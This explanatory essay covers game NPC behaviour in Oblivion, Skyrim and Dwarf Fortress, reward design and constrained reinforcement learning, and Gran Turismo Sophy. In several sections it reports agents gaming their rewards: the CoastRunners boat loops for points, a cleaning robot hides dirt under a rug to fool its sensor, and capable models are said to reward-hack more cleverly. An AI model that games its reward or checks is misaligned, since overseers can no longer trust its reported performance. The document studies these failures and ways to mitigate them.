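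In one quest in Oblivion, the player can meet a shady merchant who sells a drug called skooma. Testers kept finding the merchant dead, according to Emil Pagliarulo, who designed the quests for an assassins' guild, the Dark Brotherhood. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes Pagliarulo as saying that addicts from the local skooma den had run out and "were killing the merchant to get it".

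The finished game rules this out for three reasons:

1. A low responsibility lets a character steal what he needs, but no rule lets him kill for it.
2. Killing a man and then searching his body is a sequence of two actions in service of a goal, and the game doesn't plan sequences.
3. The merchant dies before the player arrives, so the fight would have to take place far away from the player. Gavin Carter of Bethesda told Beyond3D before the release that distant characters do simpler things and update less often, to save processing time.

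Pagliarulo may still be right about what happened. The version in testing may have had rules that Bethesda later removed. Or an addict may have tried to rob the merchant, been noticed and ended up in a fight, as can happen to thieves in the finished game. Testers could see that the merchant was dead, but even a first-hand account of why he died may be a guess.

The story of the hungry guard doesn't even have a first-hand source. It also conflicts with how theft works, since characters steal to complete a package and their responsibility almost never changes. Townspeople who stole because they noticed the guards had left would need a kind of reasoning that the game doesn't have. The story may come from the 2004 preview, which includes a hungry character who hunts in the forest, guards who pursue him for it, and theft. The Escapist retells the story but advises readers to be skeptical of some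 of these tales. It also retells, again without a source, one about a man whose job was to rake leaves and who murdered another character for his rake. In the finished game, he could at most have stolen it.

The unicorn shares a grove with minotaurs. All of them are aggressive, and aggressive creatures attack whatever they don't like. Bethesda put them in the same faction, which stops the fighting. Without that faction they would do what the story describes, so the fix is strong evidence that the fault was real. Someone forgot the same setting in the case of Rimalus and the dog.

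The staff in the last story, the Skull of Corruption, creates an evil copy of whoever it hits. Characters collect weapons and use them in fights, and a staff counts as a weapon like any other, so the character who picked it up needed no cunning. Players can exploit this in the finished game by leaving the staff where a character will take it.

Bethesda's own demonstrations added to the confusion. GameBanshee's preview of *The Elder Scrolls IV* from the E3 trade show describes a woman who practices archery, shoots badly, drinks a potion and then shoots better, "all of which was AI based". The reporter described her actions accurately but was wrong to attribute them to the AI, because Bethesda had staged the scene.

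### When the rules are reasonable and the result isn't

Carter told a less dramatic but more trustworthy story. While preparing a scene for a demonstration, he accidentally changed a package that controlled when people in a town went to find lunch. When he loaded the game, everyone in town had come to the same cheap tavern. The tavern had enough food for only a few of them, and one character began picking the others' pockets before they could eat. GameBanshee published the story before the game was released. It deserves more trust because Carter saw it happen, he blames his own mistake, and characters in the finished game can do everything he describes.

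A single mistaken edit had a large effect because the whole town shared the package. Sharing packages makes 1,000 timetables feasible. Each rule still worked as designed after the edit. People went to lunch where they were told to, and someone with low responsibility and no food took what he needed. But no rule accounted for how many people a tavern can feed.

*Dwarf Fortress*, a simulation of a colony of dwarves, produced a stranger example. After an update in late 2015, players noticed that their cats were getting sick and dying. Tarn Adams, who programs the game, explained the cause in an interview the following year. The update had added taverns, and the cats fell victim to four rules:

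1. Dwarves in a tavern sometimes spill their drinks.
2. Creatures that walk through a liquid get some of it on their feet.
3. Cats lick themselves clean, and swallow what they lick off.
4. Alcohol makes a creature drunk, and affects small creatures more than large ones.

Each of these is sensible. But Adams's cleaning code, written years earlier, counted anything a cat swallowed as a full dose, which for beer was a whole mug. This hadn't mattered when cats rarely had alcohol on their paws. The tavern put cats and spilled beer in the same place, and the cats died of alcohol poisoning after licking themselves clean.

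A tester who checked the tavern and the cat separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Adams and the players had to reconstruct the whole chain of events from dead cats in pools of vomit. Correcting the dose is enough to fix the problem without removing the taverns, the spills or the cleaning.

### What Bethesda removed

Bethesda's problem was harder than a wrong dose because it had a plot to protect. If characters can kill each other, one will eventually kill somebody the player needs. Pagliarulo compared the result to a version of *The Sims*, a game about running a household, in which the characters like to murder and steal. The team found some of this funny and enjoyed it, but some of it broke quests. "Designers need a certain amount of control over the scenarios they create", Pagliarulo wrote, which is close to what Dill calls authorial control.

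The studio cut back on theft and violence. It gave most characters a responsibility score above 30, so they don't steal. It used factions to keep some creatures from fighting, and The Escapist reports that programmer Steve Meister confirmed the team had to stop certain characters from attacking each other. Bethesda also removed addicts' ability to kill a man for his skooma, if they ever had it.

It could also have made the merchant unkillable, as it did with characters essential to the story. But players on a Dark Brotherhood quest are assassins, and might reasonably expect to be able to kill a drug dealer.

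Another reason, besides broken quests, was Bethesda's worry that players would mistake theft by characters for a bug, as at least one player did. Chris McMullen, who wrote the piece in The Escapist, once saw a character creeping along in a crouch and at first assumed a bug had locked him in that position. The character was on his way to pick someone's pocket, and a guard killed him for it. McMullen worked out that the character must have been hungry, and found this confirmed on a wiki years later.

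Howard had described the same difficulty before the release. He said unscripted behavior like Fargoth's worked, but players would have missed it or found it odd without an explanation from the developers. Isla wanted an observer to be able to guess a character's state of mind. Players can't do that with a thief who says nothing and follows a schedule they can't see, so he can look broken even when he is following his rules perfectly.

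Other causes may have mattered as much, and they are easy to overlook because they make poor anecdotes:

- **Storage.** *Oblivion*'s characters speak recorded lines, which take up space on the disc. Explaining unusual behavior to the player takes more lines. Game Informer had promised unique spoken dialogue for every character, but in the finished game they repeat the same conversations.
- **Performance.** As Carter explained, the game can't run every character in full detail all the time, so much of the promised life far from the player could only be a rough sketch.
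- **Time.** Porter (2006), in *Tales from the Edge of Oblivion*, reports that Bethesda had planned a larger part for the game's churches and an arena in every city. Lack of time reduced the arenas to one, and lack of time and space cut back the churches. Neither is an AI feature, but the AI team worked under the same deadline.

Nobody at Bethesda has said how much each of these contributed. The usual explanation, that the characters were too clever to release, is the most flattering to the studio.

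Some players regret the result. The GamesBeat essay describes the finished characters as seemingly lobotomized. Its writer had played for more than 200 hours and could recall only one odd event, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. The writer asks why Bethesda couldn't have restrained the system less, or let players restore the old settings, and guesses that the studio feared complaints from players whose quests were ruined.

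The clips that Bacon_ collects show that strange behavior did survive, but it is easy to miss because the player has to be in the right room at mealtime. The PC Gamer journalist knew the original game but first saw a character steal food in the 2025 remaster. Bethesda would have been accepting broken quests in return for events that few players would ever see.

Bethesda kept some unplanned behavior that players could see and enjoy. In the unicorn's quest, the player has to kill the unicorn, which Bethesda meant always to be an opponent. But if the player kills the minotaurs at a distance from the unicorn, it stays out of the fight, and the player can then ride it because the game treats it as a horse. Bruce Nesmith, the senior designer, told Porter that the team saw this in testing, liked it and kept it. Characters will also eat poisoned apples that the player leaves for them. GamesRadar+'s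 *Oblivion intern tried to outsmart Bethesda's AI* reports that an intern who tried to murder a character this way was stunned that it worked.

Bethesda built one such system on purpose. The designer Kurt Kuhlmann was making a quest about a village caught between two warring goblin tribes, and he needed a script that sent goblins from one dungeon to attack another. According to PC Gamer's *Oblivion's forgotten goblin wars system*, he made it work for every tribe in the game, so a war starts whenever the player steals a tribe's totem. The unicorn, the apples and the goblins all depend on something the player does, which makes the behavior easier to notice and understand and keeps it from ruining the game while the player is somewhere else.

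### Scripted scenes in *Skyrim*

Bethesda went further in this direction with *Skyrim* (2011). It reduced the scales for aggression and responsibility, now called morality, from 0–100 to 0–3, and characters seem to have lost the ability to commit crimes of their own accord. Bethesda also relied more on scripted scenes. In *Oblivion*, two characters who met assembled a conversation from general topics, and often ended up talking about mudcrabs. For *Skyrim*, writers scripted many of the conversations the player overhears, including who speaks and in what order.

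The game still reacts to events, but differently, as Nesmith, by then lead designer, describes in PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing Todd Howard*. The program detects about 30 kinds of event, such as the player stealing an item or entering a new place. When one occurs, it searches a list of quests prepared by designers and starts one whose conditions are met. If none qualifies, nothing happens. In an early example, the player kills someone, the game looks up the victim's relatives, and one of them comes looking for revenge. Howard liked it but asked for ideas that didn't involve killing.

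In *Skyrim*, a designer, rather than the character, decided that a relative such as a brother could take revenge and under what conditions. The game chooses only when it happens and which relative plays the part. Sweetser and Wiles recommend this compromise of fixed boundaries with some freedom inside them. The studio can test each quest separately and keep it away from characters who matter to the plot, but the game can only produce kinds of events that somebody thought of.

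It doesn't remove every surprise. Nesmith recalls in FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025) that several times an enemy who wanted a better weapon ran to the treasure chest the player was fighting for, took the weapon out and attacked the player with it. This behavior comes from the same habit of picking up weapons that caused the trouble with the Skull of Corruption.

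Nesmith and Bacon_ disagree about whether *Skyrim* was a step back. Bacon_ is a little sad that Bethesda toned the system down so much. Nesmith says it was deeper in *Skyrim* and that players noticed it less because it ran more smoothly. They are partly talking about different things, since individual characters have fewer settings that matter, which anyone can check, while the game as a whole keeps track of more. Nesmith worked on both games and knows what the code did, but he offers the claim about what players notice "with or without evidence", and he has an interest in defending the later design.

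His favorite example from *Oblivion* suggests that he is at least right about the noticing. During a main-story conversation, a guard chasing a deer ran past the door, shouting "You can't get away with that!"

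## Can a reward or a set of constraints give a trained character the intended behavior?

Characters in *Oblivion* follow rules that Bethesda's developers wrote, even when the results surprised those developers. A character trained by reinforcement learning has a reward instead of such rules, and the behavior that earns the most reward may not be what the designer intended.

In the best-known example, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that a good score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared.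 It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

People play the game as intended because they know that the point of a race is to finish it, but the agent had only the score to go on. Reward hacking of this kind persists ten years later, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that more capable models do it in more sophisticated ways.

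OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as training on recordings of human players or having people rate the agent's attempts. But a designer would probably try to fix the reward first, for instance by taking off points whenever the boat catches fire. Deciding how many points to take off is harder than it sounds.

### How many points for standing in lava?

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) measured how hard it is to give a trained character the intended behavior, using tasks meant to resemble the training of an NPC. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at Ubisoft La Forge, a research lab at the game publisher.

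In a small arena, an agent has to reach a green tile. It earns 1 point for arriving and small amounts for getting closer. On the way, it should look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The usual way to ask for this is to subtract a penalty for each unwanted behavior:

reward = task reward − w₁ × (not looking at marker) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

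Each bracket equals 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the three weights. If a weight is too low, the agent ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the tile.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. For each combination of weights, they trained a new agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 attempts.

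| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile, so every weight was high enough to make the agent look, and several were also low enough that it still walked to the tile. Lava, however, often lies in the way. One of the two successful agents had weights of 0.1 and 2, and the other had weights of 0.25 and 1. It is difficult to see how a designer could have guessed either pair.

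A finer search might have found a combination that met all three requirements. But each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, so a fourth would have taken 2,401 runs. Action costs in a planner have the same weakness, because the cost needed to stop a guard from stealing depends on what else he could do.

The problem extends beyond lava. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a penalty weight sets a trade-off, while the designer usually has a target level in mind for the penalized quantity. In one of their examples, a program that sorts data into two classes had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more, which reduced accuracy.

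### Setting a rate and letting training find the price

Roy and colleagues propose that the designer specify how often each behavior may occur and let training set the weights. This is a form of constrained reinforcement learning, which most earlier researchers used for safety, for example to keep robots from damaging themselves or their surroundings.

Formally, the agent should make its task reward J as large as possible while the rate Cₖ of each unwanted behavior stays at or below a limit dₖ. Training combines these into a single quantity, called the Lagrangian:

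L = J − λ₁(C₁ − d₁) − λ₂(C₂ − d₂) − …

Each λ (lambda) is a multiplier, a number that can't fall below zero. Training adjusts the agent to make L larger and the multipliers to make L smaller. If the agent breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, and raising the multiplier makes L smaller, so the multiplier goes up. If the agent is well within the limit, the bracket is negative and the multiplier goes down. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the manual for a software library, gives the plain update in one line:

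new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured rate − limit))

Suppose the designer allows the agent to be in lava 1% of the time and picks a step size of 10. If the program measures 5%, it adds 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 to the multiplier. If it measures 0.5%, it adds 10 × (0.005 − 0.01), which means it subtracts 0.05. Starting from zero, a few updates might go like this:

| Measured time in lava | Change | Multiplier afterwards |
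|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3% | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | −0.05 | 0.55 |

While the agent is in lava, it loses reward equal to the multiplier's current value, just as it would under a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the case in which the step size is zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation". The floor at zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward the agent for standing in lava.

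Suppose a shortcut through lava is worth 2 extra points per trip. The agent will take it on every trip if the penalty is below 2 points, and never if the penalty is above 2. If the designer wants the agent to take the shortcut on about one trip in ten, no fixed penalty will produce that rate, except perhaps a penalty of exactly 2, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either route. A multiplier would raise the penalty while the agent took the shortcut too often and lower it while the agent took it too rarely, so the penalty would end up near 2.

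The agent may not settle there, though, and can swing between always and never doing the behavior as the multiplier adjusts. Ramirez and colleagues prove for a small mathematical problem that every fixed weight either breaks the limit or gives up far more performance than necessary. The plain multiplier update also fails on that problem, and they needed a damped version to reach the right answer. On the 70% task, where the plain update was enough, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement.

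The limits also have to make sense to a designer. Researchers had often measured behavior in arbitrary units, and Roy and colleagues mention a team that first had to train an agent without constraints to find a reasonable limit. Roy and colleagues avoid this by counting only events that either happen or don't. The average is then the share of time the event occurs, so a designer can choose 1% without knowing the scale of the reward. The designer can also reverse a constraint by counting the moments when the event doesn't occur.

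### An agent that obeyed and did nothing else

Roy and colleagues changed the plain update in one respect before testing it with many constraints. A multiplier keeps growing for as long as the agent breaks the limit, and an agent can take a long time to discover some behavior. To simulate this delay, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the agent's performance had collapsed.

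Their remedy was to make all the weights add up to 1, including the weight on the task. Each constraint has an underlying number z, which rises and falls as before, and its weight is

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where a is a constant that stands for the task. The task gets whatever weight is left over. One constraint can still dominate when it needs to, but no weight can exceed 1.

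With this change, agents learned to reach the tile under each of five constraints separately. The limits were 10% for not looking at the marker, 40% for being off the ground, and 1% each for lava, speeding and low energy. The team then imposed all five together and trained each agent for 10 million steps, with these results over five runs per setup:

| Setup | Limits met | Task done |
|---|---|---|
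| No constraints | None | Yes, very quickly |
| Five constraints | All | No |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | All | Yes |
| The same, with the success constraint also weighting the task reward | All | Yes, and sooner |

With only the five constraints, the agent satisfied all of them but never completed its task. It can stay within its limits by keeping to safe ground and facing the marker, whereas its first attempts to reach the tile will probably take it through lava. It therefore has to violate the constraints more often for a while to get better at the task.

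Dividing a fixed total weight between the task and the constraints makes this worse. If a is 0 and every z is 2, one constraint leaves 12% of the weight for the task, while five leave only 2.6%, so the agent has little reason to leave its safe spot.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by making success another constraint. The agent had to reach the tile in at least 99% of its attempts, and a multiplier rose for as long as it fell short. This let the task gain weight in the same way as the rules. However, an agent that never reaches the tile learns little from a signal that only records success or failure. They therefore also applied the success multiplier to the ordinary task reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer, whenever that multiplier was larger than the task's own weight. In the example with every z at 2, this raises the task's share from about 2% to 16%.

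They call this a bootstrap constraint. The designer can set it high to prioritize success, or low so that it only gets the agent started and the other limits then take over.

The team also tried the method in a much larger world with hills, tunnels, multi-storey buildings, lava and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. They dropped the speed limit, which left four constraints, including spending at most 0.1% of the time in lava and succeeding in at least 80% of attempts. The agent learned to do the task within these constraints, but needed up to 50 million steps.

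The comparison with penalties isn't quite fair because agents with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps, while agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Some of the failed penalties might have done better with more training, but the largest search used over a billion steps in total without finding one good agent. In a later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concedes that each constrained run takes longer, but found this less of a burden than redesigning the reward several times. He recommends constraints as the default way to specify what an agent should do.

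Both worlds were built for research, so the experiments can't show how players would react to such a character. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) cites a recent study that still found behavior trees more viable than learned characters.

Later research gives the method some support outside games. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) extends the idea of the success constraint to robots by setting the reward to zero and describing the whole task as constraints. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines constraints with a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. The team tested it on a driving benchmark where the model plans a car's path and receives an overall score from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. Two of the team, Girgis and Christopher Pal, had worked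 on the Ubisoft study, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

| How the training treated the safety rules | Score on real scenes |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the model's earlier behavior | 0.623 |
| No reward at all if the car breaks a rule | 0.612 |
| Limits with multipliers | 0.774 |

The fixed weights in this table are the better of two versions that the team tried. Training with them still made the driving worse, because the model made more progress along the road but drove less safely. The all-or-nothing reward is in theory the strictest of these methods, but it scores a drive that breaks one rule the same as a drive that breaks them all, so the model learns little from following almost every rule.

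An older constrained method, tested under the same limits, scored 0.737 on the real scenes and was slightly ahead on harder artificial ones, 0.536 to 0.516. The advantage over fixed weights therefore doesn't depend on the new training method.

Girgis and colleagues also found an easy mistake to make. Their training method rescales rewards before using them. If the program adds the task reward and the penalties first and then rescales the sum, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else, so the agent trains on different weights from the ones the designer set. Rescaling each part separately before adding them fixes this.

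### What a limit of 1% permits

Setting a limit on a behavior also permits that behavior up to the limit. In a small world with lava and a battery, Girgis and colleagues limited both stepping on lava and running low on charge to 1%. Once the agents were well below the limits, the multipliers fell, and the rates rose again toward 1%. The method is meant to work this way, since avoiding lava more than necessary reduces reward. But a designer who sets a 1% limit will probably get a rate of about 1%, even if they hoped for less.

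The limit also applies to an average. If the castle guard may turn away one honest visitor a night, he can turn away nobody for nine nights and ten people on the tenth. He will seem broken to a player who arrives on the tenth night. Where a single occurrence of a behavior would ruin the game, the designer needs a prohibition that the game itself enforces.

Averages over several training runs hide failures in a similar way. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 runs on eight simulated robot tasks. In one case, the cost limit was 25 and the average cost over ten runs was about 17, but the standard deviation was 28, which is only possible if at least one run exceeded the limit. On another task with the same limit, the average cost was too high for all three ways of setting the multiplier,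 though only narrowly for two of them.

No method of updating the multiplier was best on every task, or even at every limit on the same task. Spoor and colleagues write that these methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design", and ask whether to train under a stricter limit than the one the agent must meet. A studio can also train several agents and keep one that stays within the limit, provided it tests each agent and doesn't rely on the average.

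Some researchers want limits that hold in each situation rather than overall. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns a different multiplier for every situation, so lava can carry a heavy penalty in one place and none in another. The multipliers from such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier does, and they can penalize safe ground because it is near a hazard. The paper proposes extra feedback to stabilize them.

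An agent that keeps to its limits in training may break them elsewhere. Girgis and colleagues aimed for 99% compliance with each of three driving rules. On new real scenes, the model avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time and drove in the right direction 98.9% of the time. On the harder artificial scenes, all three figures were between 83% and 90%. A game character faces less of this problem if it trains in the same world where players will meet it, though players will still do things it didn't see in training.

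The limits also don't hold while the agent is learning. Roy and colleagues say they care about the finished behavior, whereas much safety research tries to keep the agent within its limits throughout. Their success constraint even encourages the agent to break rules for a time. Agents can also exceed a limit after they have learned to comply. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), a simulated ant-shaped robot stayed under its limit early on, exceeded it between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, and then returned below it. A studio can accept violations during training because they happen in simulation and no player sees them. But it has to check the version it wants to keep, since longer training doesn't guarantee better compliance.

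### Dirt under the rug

Every constraint needs an event that the program can detect. Stepping in lava is easy to detect because the game already tracks the positions of the lava and the agent. A designer who wants a guard with a "cool attitude", to use Dill's example, has no such event to count. Roy admits in his thesis that some behavior may be hard to express as constraints, though he found that he could express a wide variety this way.

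Detection also matters when the agent has found a way to cheat. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies this with a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The reward depends on a simple sensor's count of squares that don't look dirty, which includes the covered ones.

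An agent trained on the sensor's count for 500 episodes covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent used a rug, and another 2 if it ended the episode carrying dirt. After 800 episodes, the new agent used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads. Both agents ended with a sensor count of 23 out of 24, so anyone looking only at the sensor would have thought them equally good.

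Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stays at 2 throughout, which makes it a fixed penalty of the kind that failed in the Ubisoft study. The penalty worked here, with only two kinds of cheating to discourage, but it wasn't enough by itself. Delivering dirt takes a long chain of correct actions that the agent was unlikely to find by chance, so half of its training data came from 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without cheating. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those recordings, and the agent's real performance fell back toward that of the cheating agent.

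The most useful part of the study is a piece of bookkeeping. Each load of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. Therefore:

sensor's gain = loads delivered + loads covered or still carried

The penalized events thus account for the whole difference between the sensor reading and what the robot achieved. For the penalized agent, the sum is 3 = 2 + 1. Since it used no rugs, it must have been carrying one load at the end, although Osei writes that its final behavior left no abandoned dirt. The figures for the cheating agent are also inconsistent, because a count of 23 means three squares changed, but the sum lists only two. These errors are small, but the whole result depends on one layout and one final run of each agent.

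The equation also suggests a stricter remedy. If the program blocked any further rugs or abandoned loads after a combined total of K, the number of loads delivered could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. Osei proves this but hasn't trained an agent with such a limit. A game designer could go further and remove the rug, as with the action for stealing food.

Either remedy requires someone to know about the loophole. Osei built the rug loophole on purpose and wrote the penalties to match it. OpenAI didn't know about the lagoon until the boat was circling in it. A success constraint could have helped even though nobody foresaw this, because a game can easily detect whether a boat finishes the race, and every attempt spent circling would have counted as a failure. The constraint would not have stopped the boat from ramming its rivals on the way.

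## What did it take to put trained agents in front of players?

Unlike OpenAI's boat, Sony AI's racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy had to beat its rivals without ramming them. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning to play *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game by Polyphony Digital, and in October 2021 the agent beat four of the world's best players. Versions of it have appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* since 2023, where they have to give a good race to players who are not champions.

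### Eight parts of one reward

Ten times a second, the agent decides how to steer and whether to accelerate or brake. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a weighted sum of eight parts:

| Part | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | Adds points for distance covered along the track, but none while the car is off course |
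| Off course | Subtracts points for time off course, more at higher speed |
| Wall | Subtracts points for time touching a wall, in proportion to the square of the speed |
| Tire slip | Subtracts points when the tires slide sideways |
| Passing | Adds points for gaining ground on a nearby car, and subtracts them for losing ground |
| Any collision | Subtracts a fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
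| Rear-end collision | Subtracts points for hitting a car in front, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Subtracts a further amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault (used on one track only) |

The agent needed a passing reward because rewarding progress alone didn't make it race. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its points rather than risk a crash by overtaking. The agent also has to lose points when a rival passes it. Otherwise, it could drop back and overtake the same car repeatedly, much as the boat circled its lagoon.

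Sony AI's team used fixed penalties and tuned their weights by hand. This method had failed with only three requirements in the Ubisoft experiments, but Sony AI had the time and hardware for a much longer search. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes years of work on the reward and access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles. Training one agent to drive in traffic took 21 consoles and 7 to 12 days.

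### Why etiquette was hard to write as a rule

Human judges, called stewards, review race collisions and decide who deserves a penalty. They accept some accidental contact and consider context, such as how the contact affected the other car. The agent receives data from the game on whether two cars touched, but not on whether anyone was at fault.

The team first tried to assign blame for collisions by formula. As the formulas became more precise, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. A likely reason is that the agent receives no penalty for a collision the formula excuses, so it can exploit any mistake in the formula to hit other drivers.

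For the final races, the team penalized every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 kilometers an hour, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so the team added the penalty for unsporting collisions there instead.

The agent's racing etiquette also depended on which opponents it trained against. People often brake a fraction of a second early before a difficult corner. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself hasn't learned to allow for this and may hit them from behind. Training only against the game's slower built-in AI made the agent too aggressive, while training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive. The team settled on a mixture of earlier agents and the built-in AI.

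Even so, a week before the first public race in July 2021, internal tests showed the agent crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking them aggressively. Polyphony Digital's testers warned that such driving would get it disqualified. According to Sony AI, the team adjusted the reward, trained new agents and tested them within the week.

### A loss in July and a win in October

Four copies of the agent raced against four top Japanese players on three tracks. First place earned 10 points and last place earned 1. Points counted double at Sarthe, the final and hardest track.

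| | July: agent–humans | October: agent–humans |
|---|---|---|
| First two tracks | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

The agent was already faster than the best humans when it drove alone, so speed doesn't explain the loss. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces it to three faults at Sarthe:

1. One car spun off the track. It had two policies (a policy is the trained program that turns observations into actions), one for driving alone and one for traffic. In the middle of a turn it switched to the traffic policy, which couldn't handle the speed it was going.
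2. The cars drove hesitantly when an opponent was 40 to 80 meters ahead, too far away to be a danger. They had rarely been in this situation in training, and relied on a signal that said only whether a car was within 75 meters, ignoring its actual distance.
3. A car braked when a human overtook it on the last lap. Its training opponents had never been able to catch up from behind, so it had little practice at being passed.

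The team had 111 days to correct this. It trained a single policy for both situations, removed the misleading signal, added practice with cars at the neglected distances, and developed better opponents. It also wrote tests that reproduced the hesitation and the braking. Wurman and colleagues describe the changes to the reward as small. The July agent lacked experience that a better reward alone would not have provided, and it wasn't exploiting its reward at Sarthe. Because the team changed so much at once, we can't tell from the October result which change mattered most.

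The October agent also received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

People also played a large part in choosing which agent raced. An agent's skills keep fluctuating after training has stopped improving it overall, so a later version may overtake a little better and take a difficult bend a little worse. The team saved versions at regular intervals and filtered them by lap times and collisions. A committee then looked at test scores, plots and videos, and picked a few that seemed both competitive and well behaved. These raced each other, and the finalists raced against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the decision. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the committee chose a polite policy for the first 2,100 meters and a more competitive one after that. Some of the etiquette that nobody could write into the reward thus came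 from people rejecting agents that lacked it.

### The version players get

The champion raced in three combinations of car and track. To sell it, the developers needed an agent stable enough to race players of every level in any car, which a member of the team calls "a different beast of a challenge" in Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality*. They released it in stages, for the PlayStation 5 only:

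| Release | What players could do |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Race it in a temporary event with four cars on four tracks |
| 2.0, November 2023 | Race it permanently, with 340 cars on nine tracks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Set up their own races, with over 500 cars and 19 tracks, and adjust the agent's cars, tire wear and fuel use |
| 3.0, December 2025 | Race it in a paid expansion with 50 events, some of them 24 hours long |

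The biggest difference from the champion is that the released agent doesn't have to drive as well as it can. Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7* describes version 2.0 as adjustable for beginners and experts alike. The agent also displays emotions in reaction to events on the track, which gives players a way to read it, as Isla wanted for the characters in *Halo 2*. Peter Wurman, who led the research, says the goal for 2.1 was an "achievable, fun racing experience".

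The wider range of cars required new research. The team found that a car's drivetrain was a better predictor of its behavior in a race than its weight, and that the network learned better when it received information about the car separately from information about race events. Before each release, automated tests ran on more than 1,000 consoles in parallel.

Version 3.0 was still the newest version in Sony AI's July 2026 account. Polyphony Digital's *Real Racing Is Here* (2025) advertises it as having the most realistic behavior yet, but neither company's announcements include figures on how often the sold agent hits other cars or how many players prefer it to the regular AI. The evidence that the sold agent works is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the champion did.

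### Learning from recordings of players

GT Sophy learned without copying anyone, but a studio with many recorded matches can start with imitation learning. The agent then copies beginners and troublemakers along with everyone else. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, compare this to a language model that picks up unhelpful and toxic replies from its training text. They tried the usual remedy for language models on an agent for *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game from 2020.

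The agent was given a small task that takes a good player about 10 seconds. A match begins on an island with three jump pads, which throw players onto the main battlefield. Human players use all three, but the agent was supposed to use a specific one. It received only the images on the screen and used the same controls as a human player.

Training went through these stages:

1. The agent learned to predict players' next actions from 9,875 hours of recorded play. It then reached some jump pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, most often the middle one.
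2. It trained further on 300 successful examples, 100 for each pad. This raised its success to 89%, spread more evenly over the three pads.
3. The researchers recorded the agent's own attempts and compared them in pairs. An attempt that reached the chosen pad beat one that reached another pad, which beat a failure. Between similar attempts, the shorter won.
4. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each attempt a score that agreed with these comparisons.
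5. The agent trained again on the best-scoring fifth of the attempts, and then by reinforcement learning for 9,600 more, with the reward model's score as its reward.

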